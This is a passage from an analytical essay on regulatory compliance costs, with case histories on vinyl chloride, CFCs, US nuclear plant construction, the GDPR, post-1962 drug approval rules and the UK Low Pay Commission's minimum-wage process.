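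Britain was also lucky in its timing. Total employment grew by about 1.9 million between 2015 and 2020, while the National Living Wage rose towards its first target. That was twice the growth official forecasters had expected, and workers who lost a job had a good chance of finding another. The Low Pay Commission could not identify a rate of economic growth that would make a higher floor safe. Among advanced economies, only France and New Zealand have higher floors than Britain relative to the median full-time wage. Dube has suggested that a floor of 70 percent of the median or more might be possible, but in his 2019 review he also wanted the commission to have a clear mandate to pause increases if jobs disappeared. Governments have mostly chosen floors they expected to do little harm, so there are few examples of the large increases employers fear most.

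## Case histories: costs that fell and opposition that faded

Some safety rules have required much bigger changes from firms than any minimum wage has. In 1974, US regulators cut the limit on vinyl chloride in the air plastics workers breathe from 500 parts per million to 1. Manufacturers warned that their plants would have to close, but they met the limit within 18 months for about a quarter of the forecast cost. A decade later, DuPont, which had led the opposition to controls on CFCs, began lobbying for them. Histories like these can show how firms complied and why they stopped objecting, which is hard to learn from statistics on costs and jobs.

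### Vinyl chloride: what the industry predicted

Factories make PVC, the plastic in many pipes, floors and electrical cables, from vinyl chloride gas. In January 1974 the chemical company B. F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its PVC plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer that struck no more than 30 Americans a year. By May, the death count had reached 13 across several companies. Manufacturers had received earlier warnings. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* (1975), Dow Chemical cut the exposure limit in its own plants from 500 to 50 ppm in 1961 and recommended that other manufacturers do the same, but none did.

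OSHA set an emergency limit of 50 ppm for vinyl chloride in April 1974. Days later, an industry-funded study found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm, and in May the agency proposed to allow no detectable level. The final rule, in October, allowed an average of 1 ppm over an eight-hour day, with peaks of up to 5 ppm for 15 minutes. Plants had to change their equipment and working methods as far as was feasible, and supply respirators wherever those changes weren't enough.

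These are the average levels that the various parties had reached, proposed or thought possible:

| | Vinyl chloride in the air |
|---|---|
| Limit before April 1974 | 500 ppm |
| Emergency limit, April 1974 | 50 ppm |
| Several Goodrich plants, early 1974 | 35–40 ppm |
| Several Goodrich plants, summer 1974 | 12–13 ppm |
| Lowest feasible level in PVC plants, according to the government's consultant | 10–15 ppm |
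| Industry's proposal, to apply from October 1976 | 10 ppm |
| Final rule | 1 ppm |

In a few months, Goodrich had almost reached the level that the industry wanted two more years to achieve. But levels in its plants were still far above 1 ppm, and OSHA had no evidence that any manufacturer had ever gotten that low.

The most alarming forecast came from Arthur D. Little, a consulting firm hired by the plastics industry. It estimated that the country could lose 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and $65 billion to $90 billion of production a year. The trade article *Availability of Polyvinyl Chloride for Wire and Cable Threatened* reported in August 1974 that this estimate assumed every PVC plant would close at once and customers would find few substitutes within a year. The estimate measured how much other industries depended on PVC, and it forecast the rule's effect only if no plant could comply. A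 representative of Hooker Chemical, one of the manufacturers, predicted at least 50,000 job losses, according to the Cry Wolf Project.

The government's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, was also pessimistic, expecting the price of vinyl chloride to rise by 4 percent if the limit was 2 to 5 ppm, but by 72 percent if plants had to reach the no-detectable level. OSHA published no cost estimate of its own. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) treats a consultant's estimate of about $1 billion as the most credible forecast from the time. This figure included new equipment, the replacement of lost capacity and higher running costs.

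The companies sued and lost. In the Second Circuit's *Society of the Plastics Industry v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), the retired Supreme Court justice Tom Clark wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". He pointed out that they had made similar predictions about the 50 ppm limit and then improved their plants greatly within weeks. If new equipment didn't reduce the gas enough, workers could still wear respirators.

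Environmental Law Reporter agreed that the medical evidence justified 1 ppm, but criticised the judges for hardly examining whether plants could achieve it. It quoted an observer who doubted that the industry would find the job any easier "just because they've got three cheerleaders". The industry's later success doesn't refute this criticism, because OSHA had admitted that any estimate of the lowest feasible level was subjective, and the judges had accepted a guess that turned out to be right.

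### How the plants met the limit

Much of the work was stopping leaks. *PVC makers move to mop up monomer emissions*, a November 1975 article in the magazine *Chemical Engineering*, describes how plants replaced screwed pipe joints with bolted or welded ones and looked for better pump seals. Many companies were also installing larger reactors, the vessels in which the gas turns into plastic. One large reactor has half as many places to leak as two small ones of the same total capacity.

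Cleaning the reactors exposed workers to especially high concentrations, because at many plants they climbed inside to chip plastic off the walls. With high-pressure water jets, plants could open reactors for cleaning at most half as often. Other methods prevented deposits from forming or dissolved them. Several were already in use. The Japanese company Shin-Etsu had coated its reactor walls for five years, and Union Carbide had washed reactors with solvent for about ten.

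Some vinyl chloride gas remains trapped in finished PVC and escapes when other firms heat the plastic to make their products. OSHA had foreseen most of the changes that plants made, but not a new process for stripping out this leftover gas. The process came into commercial use within a year of the rule, reduced workers' exposure and improved PVC production.

In a later survey, companies reported spending $228 million to $278 million. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the industry had lost little production capacity and showed few signs of financial strain or trouble supplying customers. The rule's true cost is uncertain because companies had other reasons for some of the work. They bought larger reactors mainly to raise productivity. EPA was also preparing limits on the gas that plants released into the surrounding area, and much of the same equipment would help meet both sets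 of rules.

The warnings about closures were partly right. Uniroyal announced that it would close a decades-old PVC plant in Painesville, Ohio, because meeting the OSHA and EPA standards would be too expensive. Industry spokesmen expected one or two other old plants to follow. New controls either didn't fit the equipment in such plants or cost more than the plants were worth. So even if the industry lost little capacity overall, a particular town could still lose its plant.

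OSHA took a similar risk with its 1978 lead rule, but the new technology it was counting on never arrived. By 1994, most battery-recycling smelters hadn't met even the previous limit, which was four times as high.

### The industry's view afterwards

Jerome Heckman, a lawyer for the plastics industry, helped fight the rule in court, but by 1980 he was proud of how manufacturers had complied with it. In *Regulatory Status of Polyvinyl Chloride, 1980*, Heckman (1981) recalls that Irving Selikoff, a doctor who had been a prominent critic, now called their compliance one of industry's greatest success stories.

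Heckman still defended the original warnings, arguing that plants might have had to close if OSHA hadn't made two changes to its proposal. It replaced "no detectable level" with 1 ppm, and it let workers use light cartridge masks instead of heavy breathing equipment with trailing air hoses. The numerical change was small, because the instruments OSHA had in mind could detect only about 1 ppm. The masks probably mattered more, since plants needed a practical way to protect workers while engineers reduced the leaks. Like some official forecasts, the industry's predictions were about a stricter rule than the one that took effect.

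Heckman also thought the judges had been too upset by the deaths to consider the industry's arguments. He worried most about the principle that OSHA could demand technology that didn't yet exist, which he said "continues to haunt the industrial community". In late 1979 the agency had asked for new evidence on vinyl chloride and PVC dust, and he hoped this wouldn't lead to more regulation.

Cleaner plastic also helped manufacturers with other regulators. In 1973 the government stopped a trial of PVC bottles for spirits after a distiller found vinyl chloride leaching into the drinks. The Food and Drug Administration then proposed to ban rigid PVC from food packaging more widely. Manufacturers cut the vinyl chloride left in bottle walls nearly a millionfold, and the agency never completed the ban. By 1980 the industry was petitioning to sell spirits in PVC bottles again.

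### DuPont and the end of CFCs

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that restricts CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, in September 1987. They later tightened it, and US production of CFCs was to end by 1996. According to Smith (1998), DuPont, the world's dominant producer, led the industry's opposition until the mid-1980s, set up a group for that purpose and publicly denied that the science justified cuts. Between 1986 and 1988 it instead lobbied for a binding international agreement and for larger reductions than negotiators had originally planned.

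*Du Pont*, a campaign group's history, is much less favourable. By its account, the company suspended its research into alternatives after Ronald Reagan became president, because it no longer expected political pressure, and resisted effective controls even after countries had signed the treaty. It quotes DuPont's 1987 testimony to Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation".

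The word "unilateral" may explain much of the difference between the two accounts. A treaty would bind DuPont's foreign rivals too, so the company could oppose a national rule and support an international one without changing its view of its interests.

Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that DuPont's commercial interests, including its stake in CFC substitutes, helped shape the Montreal Protocol at a time when CFCs were becoming less profitable. They also give weight to the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of US regulation.

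In a position statement, DuPont (1986) reported that its research, published in 1980, had found suitable alternatives for some uses of CFCs but not all. The company already made one, CFC-22, in large quantities, and more refrigerators and air conditioners could use it if manufacturers adapted the equipment.

In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company had already introduced substitutes for foam food packaging and for cleaning electronic circuits. It hoped that jobs making substitutes would eventually replace the lost CFC jobs. But it warned that daily life might change if other alternatives weren't ready in time. For example, airtight buildings might have to be redesigned to let in breezes.

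### What the CFC phase-out cost

Forecasts of the cost of restricting CFCs were sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Hammitt (2000), in *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared them with the cost of giving up one more unit of each chemical, which he estimated from later market prices. Forecasts from May 1986, before the Montreal Protocol, were much too high for CFC-11 and CFC-12 and slightly too low for CFC-113. Forecasts from August 1988, less than a year after the treaty, appear to have been too low. Perhaps forecasters overlooked substitutes at first and then expected too much of them, as EPA did with ethanol from grasses and farm waste.

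Whether the CFC phase-out is an example of exaggerated costs therefore depends on the date of the forecast. It also depends on what the forecast covers. Arros and Brownlee (2015), in *Overestimating the Costs of Compliance with Environmental Regulation*, reproduce several comparisons from an earlier survey:

| | Earlier estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Car air conditioning without CFCs | $650–1,200 per new car | $40–400 per new car |
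| National limits on CFCs | $2.7 billion to halve emissions within ten years (1988) | $3.8 billion to phase CFCs out within eight years (1992) |
| Halons, which also damage the ozone layer | Phase-out not considered possible (1989) | Phase-out considered feasible and affordable (1993) |

The car figures are the strongest evidence that costs fell, although the ranges are so wide that the drop could be anywhere from 38 to 97 percent. The estimated national total rose by 41 percent, but the later estimate was for twice the reduction in less time. The estimated cost per percentage point of reduction therefore fell about 30 percent, from $54 million to $38 million. However, both national figures are forecasts, so they show only that analysts had become more optimistic.

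Shortly before the 1996 deadline, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which opposes much regulation, predicted in *The High Cost Of Cool* that the CFC phase-out would cost $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for refrigeration and air conditioning in the United States. Hammitt's results can't show whether this estimate was too high, because he measured the price of the chemicals, while the estimate covers spending across the whole sector.

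By 2018, the treaty had stopped 99 percent of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

### Why firms stop objecting

One explanation is that a firm has less to gain from repeal once it has paid to comply, because it can't recover what it has already spent, which economists call a sunk cost. Suppose two manufacturers each need equipment that costs $10 million to install and $1 million a year to run, and only one of them has bought it. If the government repeals the rule, the firm that complied saves at most $1 million a year, but its competitor also avoids the $10 million, so the firm that complied may prefer to keep the rule.

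This explanation fits the plastics industry fairly well. By 1980 the equipment was in place, and Heckman was more concerned about future rules than about the cost of staying below 1 ppm. But the industry had also lost its lawsuit, and the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case. It may have stopped opposing the limit because it had no good way to continue.

When DuPont began lobbying for a treaty, it still lacked substitutes for many uses. Much of the cost of switching must still have been ahead, so sunk costs don't explain its change of position. DuPont expected to gain from future sales of its new products. Larger cuts would increase demand for them, which could also explain why it asked for those cuts. A firm that only wanted to protect its past spending would not have this reason to support a stricter rule.

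Dow's behaviour is harder to interpret. In 1974 it urged OSHA to adopt the 50 ppm limit it had used in its own plants since 1961. The limit would have forced its competitors to bear costs that Dow had already paid. But Dow had recommended the same limit to them 13 years earlier, so it may simply have thought higher levels were dangerous.

Firms may also come to value what a rule requires. A 1987 OSHA rule made grain elevators and mills control and remove dust, which can explode. The industry had disputed whether the rule was worth its cost. By the mid-1990s, the Office of Technology Assessment found that the whole sector regarded dust removal as essential. Deaths from dust fires and explosions had fallen by nearly 60 percent, although other changes may have contributed. Owners had good reason to continue, because an explosion can destroy their buildings as well as kill workers, and some of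 the cleaning needed only a broom.

After OSHA limited workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a sterilising gas, in 1984, many hospitals reduced exposure well below the new limit, including some that already met it. Managers worried about long-term health risks and lawsuits from employees. The threat of lawsuits can therefore support a safety standard, and may continue to do so if the government later relaxes the rule.

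### Famous cases and ordinary ones

People who argue that industry exaggerates the cost of new rules often cite vinyl chloride and CFCs, and they remember these cases partly because they ended well. The Office of Technology Assessment calls vinyl chloride a classic case and included it among its eight case studies because a good account already existed, but it warns that the case is a weaker guide to later rules. Since the late 1970s, OSHA has analysed feasibility in more detail and given companies more chance to challenge its estimates early, so such a large error is less likely.

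The office chose two of its other cases more or less at random, and neither shows rapid adaptation. One was the 1989 rule on powered platforms for work on tall buildings. Builders installed far fewer of the new systems than OSHA had expected, mainly because they put up fewer tall buildings.

The other was a 1988 rule that relaxed an existing requirement. Operators of mechanical presses, which stamp parts out of metal, had to trigger each stroke by hand. OSHA now allowed an electronic sensor to start the press when the operator was clear of it. Firms in western Europe already used such sensors and had become safer and more productive, so the agency expected large savings. Six years later, hardly any American firm had adopted them. The rule required an outside organisation to certify each press and its safety equipment periodically, which was a much greater obstacle than OSHA had foreseen.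 Some firms bought a different safety device that needed no outside certification. Proposals for independent audits of AI developers could run into a similar problem.

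## Case histories: costs that lasted or grew

Plastics manufacturers had to meet a fixed limit on vinyl chloride, and they could keep selling PVC while they worked towards it. The companies that built American nuclear power stations in the 1970s, by contrast, faced safety requirements that changed during construction, and they earned nothing from a station until it was finished. Their costs rose, as did the cost of bringing a new drug to market after 1962. The EU's data protection law may have done lasting harm of another kind, by discouraging people from launching new products.

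### Rising costs at nuclear plants

Economists often compare nuclear plants by overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it could be built overnight, with no interest to pay. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) collected this figure for 107 American plants. Each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the overnight cost per unit of capacity rose by about 115 percent. At that rate, three doublings would make a plant about ten times as expensive. Published forecasts assume that costs will fall by 1 to 10 percent with each doubling.

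An industry-wide average could hide designs that became cheaper, so the researchers also examined the four most widely used standard designs separately. Costs rose for all four, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest. But plants of the same design still differed from one another, so this doesn't show how costs would change if a company built the same plant repeatedly.

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*. They studied 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all reactors ever built, and saw "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology. Costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. If they are right, American rules and institutions did more than the technology to raise costs in the United States.

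Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, disagree. They point out that in the modern era costs seem to have fallen only in South Korea, and that those figures come from the country's nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They also object that Lovering and colleagues left out interest. Adding it, along with some missing engineering and labour costs, raises the total implied by the French figures from €73 billion to €106 billion. They think pooling countries is misleading because crews build reactors on site under local conditions, whereas manufacturers anywhere can learn to make cheaper solar panels. These objections weaken the claim that nuclear costs fell elsewhere, but the American increase could still have been unusually steep.

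### How much safety rules added

American regulators tightened their requirements for nuclear plants after the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst nuclear accident in the country's history. About a third of the country's nuclear fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, cites Lovering and colleagues' finding that these plants had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. He considers new requirements for half-built plants the best-documented cause of the American increase. But costs were already rising before the accident, so it can't explain the whole difference. Koomey and colleagues also note that 40 percent of all cancellations of American nuclear projects came before the accident.

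To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues first divided the cost of one standard design into 61 items and followed them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 percent of the increase. In 1988 the analysts who kept the government's database of these costs listed several reasons, including new safety rules, designs that kept changing in response, work that crews had to redo, and managers preoccupied with inspections. They thought all of this had also damaged workers' morale.

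The researchers had more detailed data on the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. About 30 percent of the increase came from inspections and other safety measures that interrupted work on site.

That figure covers only the building, whose direct cost was 3 to 4 percent of the plant's total. It may also understate the effect of safety rules, because the researchers counted some of the time workers lost to stricter quality checks under research and development, and because safety was one of the reasons for a later redesign.

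Poor productivity was another major cause. The amount of steel and concrete that workers installed per hour fell five to six times as fast at nuclear sites as in the construction industry as a whole. Skilled workers were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials, had too little space or had to wait for another crew. Better management could have solved some of these problems without any change in the rules.

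Some of the extra money also paid for safer plants. In the redesign, Westinghouse separated the steel shell from the concrete around it so that air could cool the reactor in an emergency, with less need for operators to intervene. This required steel five times as thick. The cost studies don't estimate how many accidents such changes prevent, so they can't show whether the changes were worth the expense.

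### Why changing requirements prevent learning

If a requirement changes before construction starts, engineers only have to revise their drawings, but once workers have poured the concrete, they may have to break open a wall to fit a new pipe. If they then find another crew's cables in the way, the crews wait while the engineers revise the drawings again. The next plant will be at a different stage when the same change arrives, so its builders can't simply copy the first plant's repairs.

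A change of this kind can put an industry back at the start of the learning curve. If costs fall by 20 percent with each doubling of the number of plants built, the eighth identical plant costs about half as much as the first. But if new requirements make earlier experience useless after every second plant, no plant costs less than 80 percent of the first, even if the requirements themselves cost nothing to meet.

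Delay also adds interest, which overnight costs leave out. Suppose a plant has an overnight cost of $3 billion, and its builder borrows the money evenly over the construction period at 8 percent. Interest comes to about $0.7 billion if construction takes five years and $1.5 billion if it takes ten. Interest made up about 65 percent of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1970s, compared with 35 percent for plants begun a decade earlier.

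Experience elsewhere suggests that costs can fall when builders are able to repeat their work. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that costs fell in France when the same firm built several plants of the same model. In Japan, which had supportive national policies, costs were stable between 1980 and 2011.

### Data protection and missing apps

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, two years after its adoption. Companies that handle EU residents' personal data must protect it, let people see and delete it, and often ask for consent before using it. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. Some compliance costs, such as legal advice, are fixed.

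Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps typically disappeared each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent. Of the 650 German developers the researchers surveyed, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had chosen not to launch an app they had already developed.

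The apps that disappeared had only about 3 percent of the market, so most users would hardly have missed them. The loss of new apps is potentially more serious. Use of new apps fell by 45 percent relative to the number of Android users, almost as much as the number of new apps, so the law seems to have prevented successes as well as failures. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, higher costs would mostly have deterred the failures, and use would have changed little. The researchers estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by about a third.

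These results hold only if the law was the cause, and the study has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. Either the law affected developers everywhere, or the apps disappeared for some other reason.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) think Google itself caused most of the exits. In December 2017 the company announced it would remove apps that didn't support recent versions of Android, which led to its first large clear-out in ten years. The number of apps started to fall more than a month before the law took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and its store saw no similar drop.

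Janßen and colleagues point out that apps asking for sensitive data were nearly twice as likely to disappear in the first quarter as other apps. But Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy, which could also explain the difference. The number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's removals can't explain. The evidence that the law reduced the number of new apps is therefore better than the evidence that it drove existing ones out. Even so, both stores could have been growing more slowly for other reasons, in which case the estimated loss of a third is too high.

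### Websites and their suppliers

The law also seems to have favoured large companies over small ones. Websites use outside suppliers for services such as advertising and visitor statistics, and many of these suppliers receive personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned more than 27,000 popular websites just before the law took effect and repeatedly until the end of 2018 (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2020). In the law's first week, the average number of suppliers per site fell by 15 percent, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to drop small suppliers, perhaps because large ones seemed better able to comply.

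The researchers measured the effect on competition with an index that US authorities use to assess mergers:

concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage share of all links between websites and suppliers. If three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 sites, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If they keep 48, 25 and 12 of those sites, all three have lost business, but the largest now has 56 percent of the remaining links and the index rises to about 4,250. In the study, the index rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook increased their shares.

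That increase is for the first week, when the drop in suppliers was largest. By the end of the year, websites were using as many suppliers as before. They may have found a way to comply, or they may have stopped worrying about fines because they saw little enforcement. Johnson and colleagues consider the first week a better guide to what strict enforcement would do. They had data on the number of links but not on prices, so they can't say whether the larger suppliers used their position to charge more.

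The law was meant to reduce the sharing of personal data, so its defenders can count fewer suppliers per website as partly a success. The share of new apps asking for at least one privacy-sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, also fell from about 50 percent before the law to 44 percent afterwards, though some of this decline continued an earlier trend. Neither study estimates the value of the added privacy, so a large loss of apps wouldn't by itself show that the law did more harm than good.

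Companies also had to adjust more than once. In 2018 most websites that asked for consent made it easier to accept data collection than to refuse it. The British regulator later decided that this didn't comply, because refusing has to be as easy as accepting.

### New drugs after 1962

In the early 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, almost all of them in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was effective as well as safe. Companies had introduced an average of about 42 drugs a year containing a single chemical that nobody had sold before between 1951 and 1962, and they introduced about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. By 1976 developing a new drug cost an estimated $24 million, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s.

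Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, attributes a marked fall in drug innovation to the cost of complying. Fewer new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones didn't work, so he used expert evaluations of drugs to estimate what patients had gained and lost. He concluded that they lost far more by going without effective new drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on drug purchases.

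This conclusion depends heavily on how many new drugs would have appeared without the law. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious anyway, and scientists might already have made the easiest discoveries. Economists have tried to allow for such changes by comparing the American industry with the British one, which had access to the same science but operated under different rules. The comparison can help account for a worldwide shortage of discoveries, but not for changes that affected only one of the two countries.

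The law's supporters can also point out that a disaster like thalidomide is rare but terrible, so a few years of data can't show how much preventing one is worth. An agency that demands stronger proof will approve fewer bad drugs, but it will also delay or reject more good ones. The victims of a bad drug are easy to identify, while patients who might have benefited from one that was delayed or rejected seldom know it. This may be one reason policymakers gave studies of the question an "exceedingly chilly reception", as an essay on the Cato Institute website puts it.

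For drug companies, the delay may have been as costly as the tests. Development took a couple of years in the early 1960s, but most of a decade by 1976. Suppose a patent gives a company 17 years from the start of development before competitors can copy its drug, and the drug earns $10 million a year once on sale. Two years of development leave 15 years of protected sales, worth $150 million, while nine years leave eight, worth $80 million. The company loses $70 million in sales, which a survey of compliance spending would not count.

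### When costs are likely to last

The obstacles differed by industry. Drug companies ran many trials and could get better at running them, but they still had to prove each new drug separately. Websites had little trouble keeping their existing services going, while small app developers had to decide whether a new product would earn enough to cover its fixed costs. Nuclear builders had the worst combination, since they built few plants, had to change them midway and couldn't sell any electricity until they finished. The renewable fuel standard stayed expensive because it depended on a technology that producers never managed to use on a commercial scale.

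Costs are therefore more likely to last if each product needs separate approval before it can go on sale, if requirements change during the work, or if companies rarely do the same job twice. Fixed costs can also keep small firms from affording to enter, even as the industry's average cost falls. Researchers who survey only the remaining firms will think the industry adapted better than it did.

Regulators can remove some of these obstacles, but doing so often reduces protection. Exempting plants already under construction from new requirements would let builders finish them without changing the design, but the plants would lack the latest safety features. Exempting small app developers from parts of a privacy law would leave their users with fewer rights.

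Faster approval can also reduce costs that companies cannot reduce themselves. *Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent changes in American drug regulation. In 2017 Congress renewed the fees that makers of generic drugs pay towards FDA reviews, and the accompanying changes made it easier to enter the market. More companies then entered and prices fell. Cheaper generics make it less profitable to invent new drugs, but by the paper's estimate consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from having fewer new drugs. The second change, the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020, had even larger net benefits.

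## How advisory bodies set and revise the required level

American nuclear builders suffered because regulators kept changing what they had to do. A requirement that nobody revises can also do harm, because it may prove too weak or stricter than the danger justifies. Many governments therefore ask a standing committee to recommend the required level and review it as evidence comes in. Britain has done this for its minimum wage since 1997. The United States turned a private committee's list of workplace exposure limits into law in 1971 and has barely changed most of those limits since.

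### How the Low Pay Commission reaches a figure

The Labour government created the Low Pay Commission within three months of winning the 1997 election. William Brown, who was a member, describes its first four years in *The Operation of the Low Pay Commission*. He is proud of the result, so his account may be too favourable, but he is frank about how little the members knew when they chose the first rate.

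The commission had nine members: three with a trade union background, three with an employer background and three academic specialists in labour relations. The government consulted the main union and employer federations, the TUC and the CBI, about the appointments, but members served as individuals and didn't have to report back to anyone. The employers and trade unionists clearly split only over the level of the rate and whether young workers should have a lower one.

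The government had made the commission's job easier by settling several questions in advance. Britain would have a minimum wage, and it would be the same in every region and industry. It didn't have to provide an acceptable standard of living by itself, because tax credits would top up the incomes of poor families. The commission only had to work out how to carry out these decisions well.

The commission soon found that nobody could predict the effects of a given minimum wage. Economists could list the possible effects, but they couldn't say at what wage job losses would begin. So two or three commissioners at a time went to meet low-paying employers and their workers, in places such as a sausage factory and a motorway service station. They asked how firms would cope with various rates, and what tricks competitors might use to avoid paying. Most employers had little objection to a minimum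 wage in principle. They wanted a manageable rate and a government that would make their competitors pay it too.

The members agreed to check the rate against several benchmarks before they bargained over it. They looked at what share of the workforce it would affect and how its ratio to the median wage compared with that of other countries' minimums. They also estimated how high Britain's old industry-specific minimums would have risen if the government hadn't abolished them in 1993. The chair, George Bain, then mediated a deal over a couple of days of meetings. Brown calls it a fairly conventional but unusually well-informed bargain.

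The argument over young workers ended in a compromise. The unions wanted equal pay for equal work from the age of 18, while the government feared that a high rate would worsen youth unemployment. All the members agreed that Britain trained its low-paid workers badly, so they proposed a lower "development rate" for everyone aged 18 to 20 and for older workers on approved training courses. Few employers ever used the rate for older workers, but it allowed both sides to agree.

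The official statistics on low pay were poor. One survey missed many people who earned too little to pay income tax, and the other relied on what people remembered about their pay and hours. The commission first predicted that about two million people would get a raise. It later reduced this to "well over 1.5 million" workers, and then to 1.3 million jobs. It published each correction, and few people criticised it. Brown doubts that better figures would have changed the first rate, because members relied more on what employers had told them. But if a third fewer people got a raise than expected, the first minimum wage tested the critics' warnings less severely than the commission had intended.

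### A low start, then targets from the government

The commission chose a "cautious" first rate, £3.60 an hour, because it expected firms with low profits and tough competition to struggle. According to Eurofound's *National Minimum Wage* (2000), the rate raised the national wage bill by only about 0.5 percent. The commission recommended starting in the first week of April 1999, partly because the government's annual earnings survey was due a week later and could be used to check the results. Each of its later reports drew on about 20 research projects, most of which cost only a few thousand pounds.

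Employers soon became less worried. Eurofound's *CBI and TUC give evidence to Low Pay Commission* (1999) reports that, six months after the minimum wage began, the CBI told the commission that the risks had been "contained" because of the "prudent level" of the rate. The CBI still opposed automatic increases. In Public Finance's *Minimum fuss* (2026), Matthew Percival of the CBI gives more credit to the procedure, recalling that employers' fears eased because "we didn't have a process that put jobs at risk". The economy was also booming, so nobody can tell how much of this acceptance came from the commission, the low rate or the boom.

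The Low Pay Commission then raised the minimum wage gradually, from 45.6 percent of median pay in 1999 to 52.5 percent in 2015, or less than half a percentage point a year. The commission had been told to help as many low-paid workers as possible without damaging their employment prospects. It acknowledges that a body that relies on evidence finds it hard to argue for a large increase under such instructions. Such a body can't know what a large increase would do until someone tries one.

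In 2015 the government took that decision itself. Its target of 60 percent of median pay came from a 2014 report by a panel that Bain, the commission's first chair, had led for the Resolution Foundation. Ministers have since changed the commission's instructions several times:

| Instructions | Level | Room for judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2015 | As high as possible without damaging job prospects | The commission chooses the level |
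| 2015 | 60 percent of median pay by 2020 | It can hold back if economic growth is too slow |
| 2020 | Two-thirds of median pay by 2024 | It can ask the government to review the target or the date |
| 2024 | At least two-thirds of median pay | It can go higher, after considering jobs, business and living costs |
| 2026 | Two-thirds as the "key reference point" | It weighs this against jobs, prices and the effect on business |

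The targets made a large difference. The Resolution Foundation estimates that the minimum wage rose by about two percentage points of median pay a year between 2016 and 2024, more than four times as fast as before. In 2019 Personnel Today reported that the Low Pay Commission thought the plan to reach two-thirds by 2024 was too ambitious and wanted to keep its discretion to depart from a target. In the commission's *The Minimum Wage Beyond 2024* (2023), its chair told ministers that the effects on employment had been "benign". Without the targets, the commission would probably have moved more slowly than it needed to. But job growth in the first target period was much stronger than forecast, so the commission's caution might have looked wiser in a weaker economy.

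A numerical target also caused a practical problem, because the commission has to choose the rate before median pay is known. Forecasts of pay have recently been too low, so its recommendations have fallen short of the target. In early 2024 the TUC complained that, on the latest forecasts, keeping the minimum at two-thirds of median pay would raise it by only 15 pence the next year. The actual increase was 77 pence, after a new government changed the commission's instructions and new data showed higher earnings. Employers like a published path towards a target because it helps them plan, but revisions this large make the path less useful.

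The Low Pay Commission works to a yearly timetable. In 2026 the government sent its instructions on 16 March. The commission's *LPC consultation letter 2026* (2026) asked for evidence by 26 June, and the commission gave its advice on 23 October. Ministers accepted the advice in full five days later, and employers must pay the new rates from April 2027.

This was the first recommendation under the more flexible instructions. According to IBTimes UK's *UK Government Plans Minimum Wage Increases But with Smaller Rises* (2026), the commission estimated that the adult rate would have to be £13.44 to reach two-thirds of median pay, but recommended £13.21. The recommended rate is an increase of 3.9 percent instead of 5.7 percent. The commission also recommended the pause in raising the youth rate to the adult level, because it thought weak hiring made further large increases riskier. Cominetti notes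 that some had doubted the commission would use its new freedom, because it had followed government targets for over a decade.

Ministers can reject the commission's advice, but they rarely do. In 2000 they refused to move 21-year-olds onto the full adult rate, although most already earned at least that much. In 2013 the commission recommended freezing the minimum wage for apprentices, and the business secretary raised it by 3 pence instead. Ministers have more influence by instructing the commission beforehand than by rejecting its advice.

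### American exposure limits and the private list behind them

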